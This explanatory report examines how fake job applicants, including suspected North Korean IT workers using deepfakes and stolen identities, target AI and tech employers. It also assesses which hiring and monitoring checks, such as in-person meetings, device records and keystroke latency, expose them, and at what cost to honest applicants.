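False applicants seek jobs with "AI" in the title. The person who applied to Nisos in June 2025 posed as a lead AI architect with more than a decade of experience. According to Underhill, the applicant had no public portfolio, could not provide verifiable work samples, and ended the interview abruptly when asked to demonstrate earlier work. This suggests that senior technical posts are hard to win with an invented career, though one failure is weak evidence.

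Nisos is a security firm, and an AI architect there would not have trained frontier models. Many ordinary companies now advertise for AI architects, so a team that applies for every job will apply for some of these. SecurityBrief US reports that technology companies made up 42.6% of the organisations that offered jobs to the cell behind this applicant. If each of the cell's 76 offers came from a different organisation, about 32 came from technology companies. The category is too broad to show whether any of them developed AI.

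Deepfaked candidates applied to the AI start-up Vidoc, and someone in the Wang scheme copied files from a defence contractor that works on AI. These cases show that AI work does not deter false applicants, and that some of them will take technical secrets when they can. But neither company builds frontier models, and the cases don't show that anyone has got a job at one that does under a false identity. Public cases would be a poor measure of how often this happens, because a developer that discovered such an employee would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

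### Insiders who used their own names

The best-known allegations of insider theft at leading AI companies concern people who worked under their own names. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment, apparently in the same case, in which prosecutors alleged that a Chinese national at a major American technology company uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start his own company. On that account, he already had legitimate access to the information.

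In October 2026 the FBI arrested an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the prosecutors' account. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives regularly discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

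The engineer had no authority to enter that room or attend meetings there. Prosecutors say he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. They also say he returned on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag that day. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes the accused engineer as a member of a product team, so the case closely matches the second of the three posts. If the allegations are true, an ordinary engineering job got him into the building but not into the conversations he wanted to hear, so he needed a recorder. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed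 model weights. A few hours of executives talking might be more useful to someone interested in research plans than anything on a product engineer's laptop.

Neither case, as reported, involved an invented person or a swapped face. Someone with real qualifications and the right to work in the country gains little from applying under a false name, and risks having the employer detect it. Stricter identity checks would not have kept either man out. Closer monitoring and tighter access limits might have restricted what they could reach, and would work equally well against an employee with forged papers.

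Two cases are too few to show how common each kind of insider is, and the public record over-represents insiders who use their real names, because prosecutors can name and arrest someone whose identity the employer knows. Someone working from another country under a false identity may simply stop logging in. This ease of escape is probably the greatest advantage that a false identity offers a thief at an AI developer.

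## Checks that expose a false employee

A false employee abroad can escape by logging off, so it is best to catch them before they learn anything worth stealing. Generative AI weakens checks that rely on text, pictures or a face on a screen, but it is much less effective against checks that require someone to be in a particular place or that reveal who is controlling a particular computer.

| Check | What it tests | What AI changes |
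|---|---|---|
| Background check | Whether the name and number belong to a real person with a clean record | Little, because stolen identities already passed |
| Document check | Whether a document is genuine and unaltered | Makes photographs easier to alter, but not the issuer's records |
| Liveness check | Whether a real, present person is in front of the camera | Weakens it as face swaps improve |
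| Unscripted questions | Whether the applicant has lived the life on the CV | Supplies many answers, often after a pause |
| Requested movements | Whether software is drawing the face | Newer programs cope with some movements |
| In-person interview | Whether the applicant matches the documents in the flesh | Almost nothing |
| Collecting equipment in person | Whether the person who was interviewed gets the laptop | Nothing |
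| Device monitoring | Whether someone elsewhere is controlling the laptop | Little |
| Typing delay and location | How far away the typist is | Nothing about distance |
| Working patterns | Whether hours and quality of work fit the person | Weakens it, since honest staff also run AI agents overnight |

### Why a background check can pass

A background check starts with a name, a date of birth and, in the United States, a Social Security number. The checker searches court, education and employment records for the person those details belong to. The search can show whether that person has a clean record, but not whether the applicant is that person. An applicant using a law-abiding programmer's identity may therefore pass more easily than an honest applicant with an old conviction.

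KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after such a check. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that the company wanted a principal software engineer for its internal AI team. Staff interviewed the applicant by video four times and confirmed that the face matched the photograph on the application, a stock picture altered with AI. The match did not prove identity, because the applicant had supplied both the photograph and the face on the screen. The background check came back clear because the stolen identity belonged to a real American.

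Background checks make a usable identity more expensive. In *Smile, You're on Camera*, Eldritch and García describe how García posed as an American developer willing to help a North Korean recruiter. The recruiter asked for identity documents and a Social Security number, and called a clean criminal record "very critical". He offered 20% of the salary if the developer attended interviews, or 10% for only the use of the developer's identity and laptop. On a $120,000 salary, the smaller share is $12,000 a year, compared with the $90 to $150 that Ukrainian trainers quoted for an identity and equipment.

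A good identity can make job offers much more likely. John Kurrle, an American defence contractor with top secret clearance, let others apply for jobs in his name. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports at least 88 applications and nine job offers between June and October 2025. That is about one offer for every ten applications, while the cell Nisos watched got one for every 2,200. The identity can't explain the whole gap, since few people hold such a clearance and Kurrle's accomplices may have chosen jobs where it helped.

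Kurrle's identity helped win jobs, but the longest lasted only about three weeks and paid $4,800. Another job was on a generative AI project for part of the American military. During a video call to confirm the new employee's right to work, the employer noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It had paid for 32 hours of onboarding, but dismissed the impostor before any work on the military contract began.

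Checking a work history is harder than checking a criminal record, because the applicant can also invent the employer. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said some CVs list companies that are properly registered but do no business, with a person on hand to confirm past employment (Kell, 2025, *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*). An employer that finds a referee's contact details independently is harder to fool than one that uses the details on the CV. Another Amazon security executive, CJ Moses, said applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*).

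### Documents and faces

A document check can expose forged papers through missing security features, signs of tampering or inconsistent details. Unit 42 recommends combining it with a liveness check, in which the applicant holds up the physical document and performs actions on request while software compares their face with the document photo. The liveness check tests whether the papers belong to the person on camera.

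In 2026 Eldritch and García invented a cryptocurrency start-up, Ballena Azul, and hired three developers through a recruiter to test what suspected North Korean workers would submit. They report in *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* that one developer claimed to live in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence and details of a New York bank account. The image file showed that Google's Gemini had processed it, and it carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images its AI produces.

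Another developer sent an authentic photograph of a New York licence that belonged to someone with a different name. A tool that looks only for AI editing would have passed it, but a clerk who read the name would have noticed the mismatch. These mistakes may be cruder than usual because the supposed chief executive had made a show of trusting everybody.

Comparing employees' documents with one another can expose forgeries that look fine separately. The security company Huntress examined papers from two people who had joined an Australian healthcare business as Chinese nationals. According to Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, their passports had issue dates one day apart and were photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. Both also seem to have sent a picture of the back of the same identity card, with the same damage. A forger with AI could easily vary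 such details, but these cases suggest that busy forgers often don't.

In another case, Huntress found documents with numbers that were all valid, but the photograph had probably been replaced with the false employee's face. A police photograph of a man with the same name and date of birth showed a different person. An employer that can compare the photograph on a document with the one the issuer holds doesn't have to judge how good the forgery is.

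### Questions and movements nobody rehearsed

Unscripted questions test a candidate's story rather than their documents. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests informal questions about the place where a candidate claims to live and the jobs they claim to have held. Someone who has lived there can answer at once. An impostor has to invent something, wait for a colleague's help or read an answer from a chatbot, and the pause may give them away. The pause will shrink as chatbots get faster, so follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer should work better than questions about single facts.

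Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) mentions asking candidates to call Kim Jong Un a pig. AI can't remove a candidate's fear of saying this, but the test works only on people who fear the North Korean state. A fraudster from another country would pass, as would the foreign stand-ins that IBTimes UK's *North Korea Recruits Foreign Proxies To Evade US Hiring Checks* (2026) describes.

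Asking a candidate to move their head on camera can expose face-swapping software, but not a person who shows their real face and uses someone else's name. Unit 42 suggests asking the candidate to lower an ear towards the shoulder, or to look up and then down, because face swaps work best when the face points straight at the camera. Covering part of the face has become a less dependable test.

### Meeting the applicant and handing over the laptop

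An in-person interview makes face-swapping software useless and forces someone to travel. The employer can compare the person's face with a physical identity document, and any accomplice who attends can be identified later. Amazon now conducts more of its interviews in person. No published figures seem to exist for how many false applicants drop out when an employer asks to meet them, though a suspected deepfake applicant in Japan dropped out after such a request in 2026.

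Requiring new hires to collect equipment in person counters laptop farms. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this, along with face-to-face interviews, after a local business unknowingly hired a North Korean contractor. *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the worker had recruited a New Zealand citizen to receive and operate the company's laptop. When the business dismissed the worker and refused to pay, the worker threatened to release commercial information.

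Having new hires collect their equipment from an office protects the company only if someone compares the visitor with the person who attended the interviews, because an accomplice who can accept a parcel can also visit an office. The comparison takes a few minutes and forces the false applicant to use the same local person at both stages. An employer that hires through a staffing agency may never have seen the applicant, in which case it cannot make the comparison.

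### What the laptop reveals

After hiring someone, an employer can monitor the laptop it owns instead of relying on what the applicant chooses to show. KnowBe4 caught its false engineer this way. Security software raised alerts at 9:55 pm on 15 July 2024, as the new employee transferred harmful files and ran unauthorised programs. When staff asked what was happening, the employee blamed a guide to fixing a router, declined a call and then stopped replying. The company cut the laptop off at about 10:20 pm.

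Sjouwerman says KnowBe4 lost no data and that new employees start in a restricted area without access to production systems, which serve customers. The company sells training against this kind of deception, but the story is unflattering because its own recruiters missed the fraud. Device monitoring was also only a limited success, because the software reacted to malicious files. A worker who had simply started programming might have kept the job for months.

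Monitoring software can also help detect signs that someone elsewhere is controlling a laptop. Remote-access programs are one sign, though honest support staff use them too. Remote-control devices such as the PiKVM are harder to spot, and Microsoft found that workers used them to bypass company security software.

These devices can still leave traces. Huntress found that a financial company's laptop had recorded a PiKVM being connected about four hours after the laptop joined a home wireless network. The laptop had also recorded a video capture device disguised as a webcam. Huntress then searched other customers' computers for the same two devices and found a suspected false employee who had been in a sales or marketing job for 13 days.

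Huntress, which sells this kind of monitoring, counted five likely North Korean employees among its customers' staff in 2026. Someone already suspected four of them before Huntress began investigating, so these cases are better evidence that device records can confirm a suspicion than that they can find false employees nobody has noticed. But the fifth case shows that an unprompted search can work. Checking which devices a laptop has connected to also doesn't require judging anyone's face or accent.

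### Typing delay, location and hours

Amazon exposed a false employee after detecting a typing delay too short for a colleague to notice. A staffing agency had hired a systems administrator who claimed to be in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that the laptop's security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers in Seattle, instead of a few dozen. Amazon watched the worker for a few days and examined the job application. According to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, the laptop was in Arizona, but someone was controlling it remotely through a connection that Amazon traced to China.

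Distance puts a lower limit on the delay, which better AI can't reduce. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. North-eastern China is roughly 10,000 kilometres from Arizona, so a keystroke typed there needs at least 50 milliseconds to reach the laptop and about 9 more to reach Seattle. Real cables take longer routes, and equipment along the way adds more delay, so a figure above 110 milliseconds is unsurprising.

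Inferring distance from delay is less reliable, because other things also cause delay. An honest employee in rural Arizona who connects through a high-orbit satellite would have a delay of more than 200 milliseconds. Amazon was also already looking for North Koreans, and Schmidt said it would not have found the worker otherwise, according to PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff*.

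Internet addresses and working hours are also ambiguous. Many honest people use a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, and Huntress warns that VPN use alone produces false alarms. The employees of the Australian healthcare business did less than half their work during expected business hours, and their activity peaked at 9 am North Korean time, which is also within the working day in China and Australia. The pattern mattered because the same accounts repeatedly used a VPN service associated with North Korean workers.

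### Watching suspected workers log in

Most evidence about false employees comes from employers, who start recording carefully only after they become suspicious. In both their operations, Eldritch and García recorded everything from the first login. The workers used virtual computers supplied by ANY.RUN, which sells monitored environments for studying malicious software. The researchers could see every file, website and click, and could fake a crash whenever a worker was about to do harm.

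The workers first checked that their computers were where they needed them to be, which an ordinary new employee rarely has to do. In the operation published in December 2025, the recruiter examined the hardware and searched for "where is my location". When the researchers secretly moved the connection to Germany, he noticed and complained. At Ballena Azul, the developers inspected their machines and looked up their apparent locations on the first day, and one installed Google's remote-access program.

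Both men also made the mistake of synchronising a personal Google account with the monitored machine. The recruiter's account contained tools for filling in applications automatically and supplying answers during interviews. AI had helped these people apply for jobs, but it didn't hide how they used someone else's computer.

These recordings are unusually direct evidence, but they come from a handful of people who worked for careless recruiters. One recruiter had found helpers by posting the same message on dozens of strangers' software projects. More cautious workers might have avoided the researchers and not made the same mistakes. The attribution to North Korea is also the researchers' own, though the tools and VPN service match those in other cases.

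### How many applicants Amazon has stopped

Amazon has published the largest count by a single employer. It blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean attempts between April 2024 and December 2025, and attempts rose by an average of 27% a quarter in 2025, according to HR Grapevine (2025). DiMolfetta reports that the count had reached nearly 3,900 by December 2026.

If both figures are running totals, Amazon flagged about 2,100 attempts in the past year. If attempts had kept growing by 27% a quarter, the total would have been over 3,000. The workers may have started to avoid Amazon, or AI-written work histories may now get more of them past its screening. The count includes only the applicants Amazon noticed, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

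Amazon's screening combines many weak signs. Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* describes how an AI model looks for oddities in the application, inconsistent locations, and links to nearly 200 schools that fake applicants often claim to have attended, and how people then verify the results. One sign is a phone number that begins with "+1" instead of "1", though CyberInsider notes that Amazon gives it little weight by itself.

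ITPro reports Schmidt's warning that these applicants increasingly target AI and machine learning roles. Amazon builds frontier models, but its count doesn't show how many applicants wanted jobs near them. ITPro also reports that Amazon discovered one impostor who had got through, the contractor with the slow keystrokes. Others may still be working there undetected.

### Most alarms are false when impostors are rare

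Suppose 1 in 200 applicants is false, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest people. Of 20,000 applicants, 100 would be false, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 995 of the 19,900 honest applicants. Only about 1 in 12 of the 1,085 flagged applicants would be false.

A second test makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 false applicants again, but only about 50 of the 995 honest ones. Around 62% of the people flagged twice would be impostors. But 19 of the original 100 impostors would now get through instead of 10. The second test also helps less if the same thing can trigger both, such as a bad internet connection that delays keystrokes and puts a candidate's lips out of step with their voice.

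These numbers are a reason to use cheap tests to decide whom to check more carefully, rather than whom to reject. An employer could more easily meet 131 people in person than 20,000. It would also treat the honest ones far better by meeting them than by rejecting them.

The result depends heavily on how common impostors are. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Endorsed, a start-up that sells applicant screening, found patterns linked to North Korean schemes in 47% of recent applications for remote IT jobs in the United States, up from 11% in the third quarter of 2024. This is the share that Endorsed's software flagged, and treating it as the share of impostors assumes that the software makes few mistakes. If 47% of applicants really were impostors, the test in the example would be right about 94% of the people it flagged.

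Many of the patterns also fit honest people, because false applicants choose details that many real applicants share. Flagged applicants most often claimed to come from Texas, to have studied at the University of North Texas or the University of Texas at Austin, and to have worked at Amazon, Google or Meta. Common first names included Michael, David and Sai, a name widespread in southern India. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, said that even having several of these traits should not make an applicant suspect, and that the risk lies in wider inconsistencies.

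### What the checks cost honest applicants

These checks are more likely to wrongly flag people who grew up outside the United States. Such applicants are more likely to write "+1" before a phone number, to have worked for a foreign company that American recruiters can't easily call, and to have an accent that an interviewer thinks doesn't fit their name. Millions of honest immigrants would fail the accent test, although an accent helped expose Vidoc's first deepfaked candidate.

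American law limits how far an employer can rely on impressions of a candidate. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from basing decisions on national origin or race. Immigration law also forbids discriminating by citizenship status and demanding more documents than the rules require. Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles and to act on objective signs, such as mismatched documents or unexplained locations. An interviewer who asks only candidates with Korean names to insult Kim Jong Un risks a lawsuit.

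Employers can't ignore the problem to avoid that risk, because American sanctions apply even to companies that pay a North Korean without knowing it. Welling and colleagues therefore suggest that a lawyer direct any investigation of a suspected employee and that the company record its factual reasons for each step.

Closer monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. An employer that measures typing delay learns when people work and how often they stop. KnowBe4 has suggested collecting candidates' fingerprints, which they can't replace if stolen. Restricting these checks to people with access to sensitive systems would reduce the intrusion without giving up much protection.

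An in-person check at headquarters may take an afternoon for someone who lives nearby, but it can rule out a disabled candidate, a parent without childcare or a programmer on another continent. The employer then loses some of the people remote work allowed it to hire. A company can reduce this loss by paying for travel or using a trusted local office, which a frontier AI developer filling a few sensitive posts can afford much more easily than a small firm hiring contractors.

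### When an adversary sends a real person

A state can pass every test of physical presence by sending somebody to the office, and there are hints that this already happens. Schmidt told Kell that impostors' code is "markedly lower" in quality when they work in the office than when they work remotely. He gave no figures, but his remark suggests that some of the people who come in rely on hidden help at home. The difference in quality will probably shrink as employers encourage everyone to program with AI.

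But sending a person brings back much of what made placing an insider difficult. The adversary has to find someone who resembles the documents, can lawfully enter the country and can do the job in front of colleagues. That person can work in only one office at a time, so an operation can no longer improve its chances by running dozens of identities from one room. The person can also be arrested. Kurrle, whose part in the scheme included lending his name and housing laptops, faces up to 20 years in prison. An adversary that accepts these constraints and risks is close to using the old method of candidate placement, which RAND's experts thought was largely out of a crime syndicate's reach.

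An attacker who already lives near the target and has real qualifications and a clean record could pass every check in the table without AI.
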